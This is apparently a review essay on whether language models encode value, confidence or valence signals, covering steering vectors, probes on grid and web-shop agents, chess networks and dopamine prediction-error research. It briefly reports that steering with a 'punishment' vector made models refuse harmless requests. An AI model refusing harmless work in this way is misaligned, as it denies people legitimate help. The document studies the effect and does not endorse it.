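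Outside the maze, steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse harmless requests, express uncertainty and backtrack excessively. Steering with the reward vector had the opposite effects. The axis also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to math problems and to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. This held even among answers given with similar confidence, so the axis carries some information about correctness that the confidence measure lacks. However, this comparison controls only for that measure, and answers in the same confidence group can still differ somewhat in confidence.

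The vectors have the same steering effects in models never trained on the maze, including models that have only been pretrained on text. In those models, however, the vectors don't distinguish the maze's good tiles from its bad ones. Han and colleagues conclude that training connects the new task to a direction that already exists.

A pretrained model has never received a reward for completing a task, so the original direction can't be an estimate of return learned from reward. It more likely comes from human writing, which is full of people whose efforts are succeeding or failing. Representing whether a person's efforts are succeeding, whoever the person is, would help a model predict such writing.

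### From the last move to the total reward

Han and colleagues' vectors distinguish moves by the tile they lead to. That is closer to the immediate reward than to the return, because a run can reach a good tile after losing many points and may lose more afterwards. No one has shown that the vectors track a run's total reward. When a reader asked whether they do, Han said it was unknown but expected a relationship.

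Li and colleagues come closest to measuring whether such a direction tracks the remaining return. They studied a related direction, the difference between hidden states after good and bad outcomes, in a maze where an unavoidable wind carries the agent to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In half the runs, a message announced the destination three steps in advance. They calculated the remaining return at each point and measured how much the direction improved a prediction of it based on surprise, position, turn and progress. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B before and after training on Han and colleagues' maze.

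| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the explained variation in remaining return that the direction adds | 3% | 38% |
| The same, when a message states the score change as a number | 4% | 30% |
| Above-chance performance kept when moving from announced to unannounced outcomes | 24% | 40% |
| Share of the announcement's effect on actions that disappears when the direction is removed at three layers | 2% | 19% |

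Before maze training, the direction contained almost no extra information about remaining return. In three other models without maze training, it added less than 2%. After maze training, the first model's direction contained a good deal of extra information, which is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make such a direction more like a value function.

The size of the change is uncertain. A second training run, with a smaller batch and a different schedule, gave a share of only about 9%. The return came from a reference model of the maze rather than from sampled continuations by the agent, so it is not exactly the value of the agent's own policy. The trained model also visited different states from the untrained one, which may explain part of the difference.

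Li and colleagues also found that the direction differs from a value function in one respect. Once the wind has delivered its points, they are no longer part of the remaining return, but the direction still separated good outcomes from bad ones. Its reading also depended on how the outcome was conveyed to the model. In untrained Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted to announced outcomes had an AUROC of 0.83 on other announced outcomes but only 0.58 on unannounced ones, even though a message gave the score change in both cases.

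To find the source of the gap, they edited the transcripts. Swapping only the announcements of good and bad outcomes slightly reversed the gap in readings one turn after the wind. Swapping the reports of where the agent had landed reduced it by only 18%. The direction seems to reflect good or bad news the model has read at least as much as an estimate of what is still to come. After training, Han and colleagues' own pair of vectors became less sensitive to this difference, keeping 75% of their above-chance performance across the two conditions, compared with 22% before.

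### Expected success or confidence

Of the three interpretations, confidence in an answer has the best-understood mechanism. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to rate its confidence in them. They wanted to know whether the model works out a rating only when asked or has already evaluated the answer by then.

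The evidence favours the second possibility. Steering at the line break after the answer raised or lowered the rating, although the model had not yet reached the request for one. Steering at the next token had no effect. When the researchers copied the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence trial, the rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two trials with similar confidence caused no comparable shift. The hidden state also explained variation in the ratings that the answer's token probabilities did not.

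Here the model evaluates its own work, stores the evaluation and uses it later. But the evaluation is of an answer that already exists, and in these experiments the model uses it to report a rating. Steering just before the answer began did not change the rating.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that such confidence signals may be one component of the value axis. The readings before "yes" and "no" replies fit that idea well. Other results are harder to explain as confidence in a finished answer, because the reading changes partway through a solution and differs between prompts before the model has written anything.

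For the latter, they took readings on 57,432 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Requests to extract information from a text made up 33% of the prompts in the highest quarter of readings and none in the lowest. Open-ended and politically sensitive questions were more common among prompts with low readings, and "is Taiwan China?" had one of the lowest. These patterns were nearly absent in the base model. An estimate of likely success would behave this way, but so would an estimate of how certain the model can be about what to say.

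Neither study tested the case that would separate the two, a doubtful answer that the model can easily check.

An estimate of expected success should apply to any task the model attempts. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes a direction that predicts success before a model starts to answer. The direction was fitted to trivia questions and also worked on other factual datasets, but it failed on school arithmetic. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar limit, in which probes for truthfulness transferred between similar tasks but not between very different ones. The welfare axis is more promising because it distinguishes correct from incorrect answers in both mathematics and general knowledge. The value axis also responds in several domains, but its mathematical test used stated confidence instead of correctness.

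### Expected success or valence

Valence is harder to rule out. Han and colleagues found that their punishment vector aligns with the model's representations of negative emotions, and that steering with it makes the model describe itself more gloomily as well as lowering its confidence. Some overlap is to be expected, since Lu and colleagues found a single dominant dimension of evaluative judgment.

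In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a vector by contrasting short passages about emotional states such as contentment and relief with passages about states such as distress and dread. A model then wrote about visits to two meaningless "zones". They had the model process the same text again, and added the vector only during the passages about one zone. Then they stopped adding the vector and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

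The model tended to favour a zone paired with the positive vector and avoid one paired with the negative vector, although the visible text was identical in every condition. The effect was robust in five of seven models, and random directions had much smaller effects. The effect was about as strong when the passages described visits by another person, Maya. The model seems to have stored a good or bad property of the zone rather than an estimate of its own prospects.

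Valence and success are hard to separate, even in the materials. One of Berg and Kaiser's positive passages describes code that compiles on the first try. A direction built from pleasant and unpleasant feelings will therefore contain some information about success, and a direction built from success and failure will probably contain some information about feelings.

*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, a 2026 forum post, makes a related distinction between noticing that a task has failed, which is useful, and refusing harmless requests afterwards, which is an overreaction. The welfare axis combines the two, so pushing it upwards might make a model react less badly to failure but also less able to notice it.

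On present evidence, the value axis seems to reflect the model's confidence in its current course of action, though it also responds somewhat to how polished the work looks. The welfare axis is broader and closer to valence, though training on a task can make it carry information about return. A decisive experiment would vary emotional tone and the chance of success independently, such as by having a model write tragedies and comedies, some well and some badly.

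### Dependence, use and learning

Swapping the emoji only partly tests whether the welfare axis depends on the goal. The swap changes the goal, but it also requires training a new model and calculating new vectors, so it doesn't show that a fixed direction responds when the goal changes. Li and colleagues used the prompt to vary the rule that assigns scores to symbols, and their direction still separated good outcomes from bad. However, a message in those transcripts also stated the score change, so the model could have read from it whether the score rose or fell, without relating the outcome to its goal.

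For the use test, successful steering is weaker evidence than it appears. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means direction for truthfulness in a Gemma model had an AUROC of only 0.596, barely better than guessing, yet adding it still changed the model's answers. Conversely, Kirin's probe could predict correctness before the answer, but Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction and none consistently changed the success rate on new questions.

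Removing a direction is more informative, because it shows whether the model normally relies on it. In untrained Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues found that adding their direction at its natural strength changed 3.8% of actions, compared with at most 1% for random directions. But the model did not depend on the direction much, since removing it at one layer reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements only from 0.313 to 0.303.

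The 19% reduction after maze training suggests that the model had come to rely on the direction more, at least at the layers tested. Information about the announcement could still reach the output by other routes, so the true dependence may be larger. But this is not evidence that the model uses the direction to choose better actions, because no action could avoid the wind or change where the agent landed.

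Several results show that training can strengthen the link between these directions and behaviour. Berg and Kaiser compared successive versions of OLMo-2-32B, an open model with published checkpoints. The effect of hidden valence on choice was nearly absent after pretraining, small after supervised fine-tuning and close to its final size after DPO. The valence vector hardly changed, so training seems to have given an existing direction a new influence on choices. The word-preference experiment and the maze training are consistent with this interpretation.

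None of this meets the learning test, which requires changes driven by prediction errors. A suitable experiment would equally reward two actions, one that already reads high on the axis and one that reads low, and check whether the low reading rises more. Han and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a simpler explanation, because most of their effects persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples and receives no reward.

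## Whether agents act on the action values they encode

To choose its next action, an agent needs to compare the values of its options, not just estimate how well the run is going. Suppose a coding agent has a 0.6 chance of success and can either rerun the tests or rewrite a function. The 0.6 is the same for both options, so the agent can't use it to choose between them. It can compare their action values, say 0.65 for the tests and 0.4 for the rewrite, or their advantages, +0.05 and −0.2.

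An agent can still use state values to choose an action indirectly, by predicting the state each action leads to and picking the action whose predicted state has the highest value. Chess programs do this through search, and a language model could do it in its written reasoning. Without such predictions, a single signal like the value axis can help an agent decide whether to change its approach, but it can't help the agent choose among the alternatives.

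### The grid and the web shop

Luo and colleagues looked for action values in three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. They started from looping, a common failure in which an agent repeats the same few moves even though its observations favour another. They asked whether a looping agent fails to evaluate its options, or evaluates them correctly and still chooses badly.

In the first task, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5×5 grid with obstacles. It observes only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell it has observed so far. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 12.6% of 1,400 maps and looped on 81% of them. The other two models succeeded on 55% to 58%.

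Luo and colleagues set the target value of each move to minus the length of the shortest path from the resulting cell to the goal. They calculated this path on the map as revealed so far and treated unseen cells as free. A linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The baseline was Manhattan distance, which counts the rows and columns between a cell and the goal and ignores obstacles.

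The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits a written request, and it receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase fits. Luo and colleagues could not compute the values from a map here, so they estimated them from the agent's own behaviour. On pages that listed several products, they sampled 48 actions from the model and kept its top choice and up to two frequent alternatives. For each of these actions, they ran 40 continuations and averaged the final rewards.

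The WebShop probe compared the activations at two products' identifiers in the prompt and predicted which product had the higher average. The baseline used TF-IDF to measure word overlap between the product and the request, giving rare words more weight.

The grid probes ranked moves well even where an obstacle forced a detour and Manhattan distance gave the wrong order. The WebShop probes ranked about 80% of pairs correctly, on a task where TF-IDF was a strong baseline.

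The table shows how often the probe and the policy were right at the same decision, in per cent.

| Task and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only policy right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
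| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

Luo and colleagues call this pattern value-policy dissociation. The difference between the two middle columns always equals the probe's accuracy minus the policy's accuracy, so the asymmetry means only that the probe was more accurate. That is not surprising, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of the task, while the model had only instructions.

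In WebShop, the policy picked the better product 49% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The comparisons included only products that the model was fairly likely to click, so they left out most of the obviously bad options. They also included every pair whose averages differed, however slightly, so some of the "wrong" choices reduced the reward only slightly.

### Natural value transport

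If the model has the right ranking of actions but doesn't use it, strengthening the ranking might improve its choices. Steering along the probe's direction may not do this, because the direction that best reads a quantity from hidden states is often not the direction in which they change when that quantity changes.

Suppose one activation equals the value plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise. But when the value rises, only the first activation changes. Steering along the probe's direction raises the first and lowers the second, which a change in value would not normally do, so later layers may not respond as they would to a real change.

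A probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the one in which the hidden states vary with the label. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the median cosine between the two directions was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for another.

Luo and colleagues therefore learned the second kind of direction, with a method they call natural value transport. They collected pairs of cases with different action values, recorded the difference in values Δv and in hidden states Δh, and fitted a matrix B so that

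Δh ≈ B Δv

To raise one action's value relative to another's by a chosen amount δv, they added Bδv to the hidden states. In the grid, each pair was two prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. In WebShop, each pair was two products on the same page.

They then measured how the odds of choosing the probe's favoured action changed with the strength of the edit. Steering along the probe's direction, scaled to produce the intended change in the probe's output, had little effect at any layer. This was partly because the edits were small. Edits along the same direction had some effect when they were as large as those made by natural value transport, but only at certain layers and with no consistent pattern across tasks. Natural value transport shifted choices more consistently, mainly in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor a shuffled version of the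 method reproduced this pattern.

Finally, they combined the two tools during whole runs. The probe identified the better action, and the transport edit pushed the model towards it. The outcome in the table is the success rate for the grid and the average reward for WebShop.

| Task and model | Runs | Outcome without steering | Outcome with steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 24% |
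| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 17% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 37% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 17% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55% |

All six outcomes improved, but two of the grid gains are small for a sample of 100 maps. With independent samples of that size, the difference between two success rates near 60% would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, though using the same maps in both conditions should make the comparison more precise. In the grid, the procedure also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the probe's best valid move, so the probe sometimes determined the action directly.

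The edit passed on only part of the probe's information. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right in 98% of states, so an agent that followed it should have reached the goal on far more than 30% of the maps.

The gains show that the probe's ranking is useful and that editing the hidden states can make the output reflect it. They don't show that the model uses the ranking on its own, since the researchers trained the probe and used it to set the direction of every edit. In the grid, the researchers derived the edit from prompts in which a cell became blocked, and they acknowledge that other information may change along with value. The edit might therefore work by altering the model's map of the grid rather than its evaluation of the moves. Decoding the map after an edit would help show whether the map had changed.

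### What the probes may detect

Luo and colleagues note that the grid target is a distance, not an estimate of the policy's own return. The two can differ greatly for a weak agent. Qwen2.5-7B failed on seven maps out of eight, so its chance of success may be nearly as low after a good move as after a bad one. The target is closer to the value for a perfect navigator who assumes unseen cells are free.

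The probe may also use other information in the activations to compute distance. In a separate test, linear probes recovered the status of all 25 cells without error in 72% to 80% of states. Another set of probes predicted the distance to the goal from every cell, including cells the agent could not reach in one move. This could mean that the model computes something like a full value map, as a planning algorithm would, or that the activations contain enough detail about the agent, goal and obstacles for a linear probe to work out the distances.

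The detours favour the first explanation, because the length of a path around obstacles is not a simple sum of their positions. But a 5×5 grid allows few kinds of detour, and a probe trained on 1,200 maps might learn an approximate penalty for each blocked cell. A useful control would be to train the same kind of probe on a plain encoding of the map instead of the model's activations.

WebShop avoids the first problem because the target is the average reward the model itself goes on to earn. The signal's location is also informative, because product identifiers are arbitrary codes and any information about a product's merits at those tokens must come from the model's processing of the rest of the page.

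That information may still reflect relevance to the request rather than expected reward. The order of the search results might also predict which product is better, and a probe could easily decode a product's position in the list. Relevance and value differ when the agent is likely to mishandle a good product. Qwen2.5-32B bought something in only about half of its WebShop runs, often because it kept browsing until its steps ran out. A perfectly matched product has a low value if the agent tends to open it and then move on. A probe that ranked such a product low would be much better evidence that the agent encodes value.

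A fair comparison with the policy also requires a target that uses only information available to the agent. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents manage an inventory for 26 weeks, compares agents with a reference policy that has only the information they have. Otherwise, the shortfall would combine what an agent did not know with what it knew but did not act on. The grid target meets this condition because it uses only revealed cells. The WebShop target does not fully meet it, because the continuations depend on product pages the agent has not yet opened. The probe's success on new tasks shows that much of the difference was predictable in advance, but the probe was trained on many labelled outcomes that the agent never received.

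### Belief and action in other agents

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a similar gap. Three open-weight models played repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and a linear probe estimated the opponent's strategy from each model's hidden states. Playing the best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

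They also trained a linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt, a control that the grid study lacks. This predictor stayed near chance for harder quantities but came close to the hidden-state probe for the opponent's strategy, which is roughly how often the opponent has played each action. The 95% figure therefore shows that the models failed to use helpful information, but not that they had computed it internally. The estimates that the models gave in words when asked are better evidence that they had, because best responses to those estimates would also have beaten their play. The models played worse than these best responses partly because they tended to choose whichever action was labelled "A".

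*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool as necessary for a question if the model fails at least once in ten attempts without it. This target depends on the policy, as value does. Across four models, tool use did not match necessity on 27% to 54% of arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of factual questions. Using a probe for necessity to force or block tool calls reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4%.

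Some mismatches may be reasonable decisions, because a model that is right nine times out of ten without a tool might sensibly skip it if calling it has a downside. Cheng and colleagues also found that the probe directions for needing a tool and calling one were nearly orthogonal in the last layers, which they think explains the gap. But probe weights are a poor guide to how a model organises information. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, probes and difference-of-means vectors classified errors about equally well despite having very different geometry.

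Reasoning before acting may narrow the gap. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key and a locked door. They measured how much value the chosen move lost compared with the best move given the agent's decoded belief about its state. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the probes located the agent less accurately afterwards. However, the values came from a model fitted to the agent's own choices, and before reasoning that model predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the gap measured before reasoning may therefore be due to a poor value model.

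Their interventions suggest that the decision depends heavily on the written reasoning. Steering towards a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, no more often than steering in a random direction did. Adding a sentence that called the second-favourite action correct switched the model's preference in 62.5% of cases, even when the model had given its eventual choice a probability of at least 95%. Models that reason at length may compare actions largely in the text, where a probe on the prompt cannot detect the comparison.

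### Game-playing networks

Some networks have a value function by design, which makes them a helpful comparison. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, has a policy head that gives a probability for each move and a value head that gives the probabilities of a win, draw and loss. In normal play, a search combines the two outputs.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied a chess network's policy head without search. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the network's intermediate layers favoured the winning move but its final output did not. In 97.0% of them, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy preferred.

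This resembles the dissociation in language models, but the value head's estimate did not reflect the win until the correct move was made. Its average estimate of the winning chance was 21.6% before the move, in line with the policy's poor choice, and 75.6% after it. The network could compare the options accurately only when something else, such as search, made each move and evaluated the result.

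Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the value head satisfies the Bellman equation by comparing its direct estimate with the average of its estimates after each possible move, weighted by the policy's probabilities. For failed puzzles, the average winning chances were 21.6% and 23.0%. The gap was larger for solved puzzles, at 63.0% and 70.4%, mainly because the direct estimate gave too much weight to draws. This purpose-built value function therefore satisfies the equation only roughly, even in averages over thousands of positions.

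The policy probably failed these puzzles because its late layers favored safe moves, overriding a correct calculation. Steering against one of these preferences recovered 71.7% of the failed puzzles. The policy is trained to match the output of a search, and in these positions that search would have put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training targets would not have favored caution here.

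The reverse mismatch also occurs. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero, on which Leela's training is based, to play tic-tac-toe. It learned to play optimally, but its value estimates were badly wrong in many positions it had rarely or never visited. In one, the policy picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training objective rewards accuracy in the policy and in the value estimate, but has no term for agreement between them.

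There is less evidence on whether a policy develops value estimates when a separate network, the critic, already supplies them. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, examined agents trained to play Pong with PPO. They could read the critic's value from the policy network only with a probe trained on the critic's outputs. An unsupervised method mostly found which side the ball was on instead. They did not measure the probes' accuracy, so the result is preliminary.

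### Whether an unused value is a value function

A ranking of actions that has no influence on the agent's choice would not satisfy the estimate reading. One reply is that the model computes action values, but later layers sometimes fail to read them. Sobotka and colleagues point out that every later component begins by applying a linear map to the hidden state, so it can access anything a linear probe can recover. This shows that the model could use the information, but not that it ever does. A Leela-style explanation, in which a stronger habit overrides a real evaluation, requires evidence that the evaluation normally contributes to the choice.

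Decisions the agent gets right are the best place to look for that evidence. Sandmann and colleagues cut a single attention link in Leela that carries information about a future move, using failed puzzles where the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other links in the same attention head. The calculation about the future move therefore contributed to ranking the correct move first, before the last layer overrode that ranking.

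Luo and colleagues added value information but did not remove it. If removing it made the agents' good choices worse, their errors would look like cases where something else outweighed a genuine estimate. If removing it made no difference, the ranking would more likely be a by-product of representing the map or the product page. Until someone runs that experiment, the results support the information reading for action values and leave the estimate reading open.

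## Reward prediction errors in the brain

On the critic reading, a system corrects its value estimates through prediction errors. The best-studied natural candidate for such a system is the dopamine system of the mammalian brain. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send signals to areas involved in motivation and choice, including the striatum. The early evidence that their activity is a prediction error was correlational, much like the evidence from probes in language models. It became convincing only when researchers started to intervene on that activity.

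### From the reward to the cue

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from single neurons in monkeys with a model that learns by temporal differences. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and received a drop of juice for doing so. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came at the light instead, and the juice no longer produced one. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their normal rate exactly when the juice would have arrived.

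The dip is the most informative of these results. It came more than a second after the light, with no other stimulus in between, so it can't be a response to anything the monkey saw or tasted. The brain must have predicted when the juice would come.

A temporal difference error behaves the same way. In the invented example below, the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and each error moves the previous estimate halfway towards its target. Two estimates, one for each half of the wait between light and juice, start at zero. The value before the light stays at zero because the animal can't tell when the light will come.

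| Trial | Error at the light | Error halfway through the wait | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.375 | +0.125 |
| After many trials | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice omitted | +1 | 0 | −1 |

By the third trial, the two estimates are 0.25 and 0.75. The light therefore raises the value by 0.25, the midpoint raises it by another 0.5, and the juice exceeds the last estimate by 0.25. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine as a temporal difference error*, describe how the error moves earlier in the interval like this from one trial to the next. The error stops at the cue as long as nothing reliably predicts the cue.

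Schultz and colleagues ran the same kind of model with 20 time steps between cue and reward. To get the timing of the dip right, they gave the cue a separate weight for every step after its onset. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents the time since a stimulus, so the fit rested partly on an assumption about the animal's state. The fit was also imperfect, since between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded in these ways, and new stimuli could also activate them for a few presentations.

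### Learning from errors or from pairings

The response might move from juice to light simply because dopamine neurons come to respond to anything that often precedes a reward. Psychologists had a test, called blocking, that distinguishes this from learning by prediction error. If one cue already predicts a reward perfectly and a second cue is then added beside it, the second cue is paired with the reward just as reliably, but the reward is no surprise. Only an animal that learns from pairings alone should learn about the second cue.

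Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, ran this test on monkeys with four pictures.

| Stage | Blocked picture (X) | Control picture (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| First training | A, then juice | B, then nothing |
| Second training | A and X together, then juice | B and Y together, then juice |
| Test | X alone | Y alone |

X and Y preceded juice equally often, but the juice was surprising only after B and Y. In the test, the monkeys licked in anticipation for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 milliseconds after X. Eye-movement recordings showed that they had looked at X, so they had not missed it.

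The neurons followed the same pattern. Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 responded to Y but not to X, and none responded only to X. Another 16 responded to both, which Waelti and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the pictures, since 13 of the 16 had also responded to B before it was paired with juice. When the juice did not arrive, activity dipped in 30 of the 85 neurons after Y and in only one after X.

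They also recorded activity at the time of the reward, while the monkeys were still learning. In the early trials of the second stage, juice activated 19 of 38 neurons after B and Y, but only 9 after A and X. So dopamine responses were stronger in the trials that produced learning.

### Artificial errors

Even so, the dopamine response and the learning could both result from an error that some other part of the brain computes. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013) using optogenetics, which makes genetically modified neurons fire when a laser shines on them. They taught rats that a sound predicts sugar water, then added a visual cue to the sound. Normally the sound would block learning about the visual cue. But in one group, they activated dopamine neurons for one second as the sugar water arrived, to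 imitate a positive prediction error.

When the visual cue later appeared alone, these rats spent more time at the sugar port on the first test trial than either control group. One had received the same stimulation between trials, and the other had received the laser light but lacked the protein that makes neurons respond to it. The effect was brief, and the difference between groups was not quite significant when averaged over all three test trials (p = 0.055).

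The stimulation might have made the sugar water more rewarding, which would have caused a genuine prediction error. To check, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the neurons while rats drank one of two equally preferred flavours, and the rats' preference did not change. In another experiment, they replaced the sugar water with plain water. Control rats quickly lost interest in the cue, while rats that received stimulation with the water largely kept responding. The next day, without stimulation, those rats still went to the port faster than the control rats but no longer spent more time there.

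These experiments concern dopamine at the time of the reward. The burst at a cue is harder to interpret, because it could be either the prediction of reward or the error that occurs when that prediction suddenly rises. To distinguish between these, Maes et al. (2020) suppressed dopamine activity at the start of a cue that already predicted reward (*Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*).

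If the burst is an error, suppressing it should prevent second-order conditioning, in which animals learn about a new cue that comes before the old one. If the burst is the prediction, suppressing it should make the reward surprising again and so prevent blocking. Maes and colleagues found that suppression prevented second-order conditioning but not blocking, which supports the interpretation that the burst is an error.

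### Many predictions at once

In the standard theory, the brain learns a single prediction, the average reward. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the brain instead learns many predictions in parallel, some optimistic and some pessimistic. The idea came from artificial intelligence research.

Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A learner that gives positive and negative errors the same weight will settle on a prediction of 5. One that gives positive errors three times the weight will settle on 7.5, where the weighted positive error of 3 × 2.5 balances the negative error of 7.5. With the weights reversed, the prediction will be 2.5. Together, such predictions describe the spread of possible rewards as well as their average.

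Dabney and colleagues tested the theory on recordings from single neurons in the mouse midbrain. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* lists four findings. The neurons differed in the reward size at which their response changed from a dip to a burst, and in how heavily they weighted positive errors against negative ones. These two differences were correlated, and the researchers could decode the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses. The correlation is the strongest evidence, because random variation between neurons would not produce it.

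*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region. Those neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises.

A researcher who looks for a single value signal in a brain or a language model could therefore find an average and miss the underlying code for the distribution of returns. Less would be lost if an agent's run can only pass or fail, because the probability of success then determines the whole distribution.

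### Ramps towards a goal

Dopamine in the striatum can also climb steadily for several seconds as an animal approaches a reward. This climb is the closest biological parallel to a progress signal in an agent. *Tamping Ramping* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2015) explains that it was awkward for the standard theory because earlier stimuli predict it, and a prediction error should not be predictable.

Some researchers interpreted the ramp as discounted value, which rises as a reward gets closer and would give the animal a growing reason to keep going. *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (Kim, Malik et al., 2019) describes several studies with this interpretation. In one, the researchers found no ramps in the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons and concluded that ramps must arise locally, where the neurons' axons end in the striatum.

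Kim and colleagues argued that a ramp could also be a prediction error. Before any reward arrives, the error is roughly the change in value from one moment to the next. If value rises ever more steeply near the goal, the error rises too. For example, values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 grow by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Researchers therefore can't tell from an ordinary approach to a reward whether a ramp represents value or prediction error.

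To separate them, the researchers put mice in a virtual corridor with water at the end and measured the activity of dopamine axons in the striatum. The scene moved at a constant speed whether or not the mouse ran. On some trials, they changed the journey.

| Change | Expected if dopamine tracks value | Expected if it tracks change in value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long or short jump to the same point | A step up to the same level, then a further climb | A brief burst, larger for the long jump | Bursts that peaked at 2.25 (long) and 1.35 (short) times the height of the normal ramp |
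| A five-second pause | A steady level | A fall to baseline | A fall to baseline, then a burst when the scene moved again |
| Double or half speed | The same level at the goal | A higher level at double speed, a lower one at half speed | Higher at double speed, lower at half speed |

The pause alone can't distinguish value from prediction error, because a mouse might conclude that the trial was over, and then value would fall too. The responses to the jumps and speed changes are harder to explain as value. Jumps of equal length also produced larger bursts when they started closer to the goal, as expected if value rises more steeply there. Models based on value and on prediction error fitted the data from unaltered trials about equally well, so only the interventions could decide between them. Kim and colleagues also found ramps in the firing of midbrain neurons, which removes one reason for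 treating ramps as a separate, local signal.

These results show that the ramp behaves like a change in value, but they don't explain why it persists. In the worked example, training removes the errors between the cue and the reward. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* reports that in another virtual-reality task the ramp became steeper as mice learned, although a model that learns action values could reproduce this. Lloyd and Dayan offer three possible explanations for ramps, including the gradual resolution of uncertainty about when the animal will act. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) links ramps to the timescale of the animal's surroundings. If the ramp is a prediction error, the values behind it satisfy the Bellman equation only roughly, as do those of the chess network Leela.

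### Cells that mark progress

Some neurons track progress towards a goal, but their activity doesn't behave like value or prediction error. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained mice on a series of tasks in a 3 × 3 maze. In every task, the mice had to visit four water rewards in a repeating order, but the reward locations differed between tasks. Experienced mice had learned the loop well enough to go straight from the fourth reward back to the first on their first attempt at a new task.

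In the medial frontal cortex, 74% of neurons responded to how far the mouse had progressed towards its next reward. Each of these "goal-progress cells" fired most at a particular stage of the journey, such as early on, in the middle or just before the end. The firing pattern stretched for distant goals and shrank for near ones, and it stayed largely the same when the goals moved. Running speed, elapsed time and physical distance did not explain these responses.

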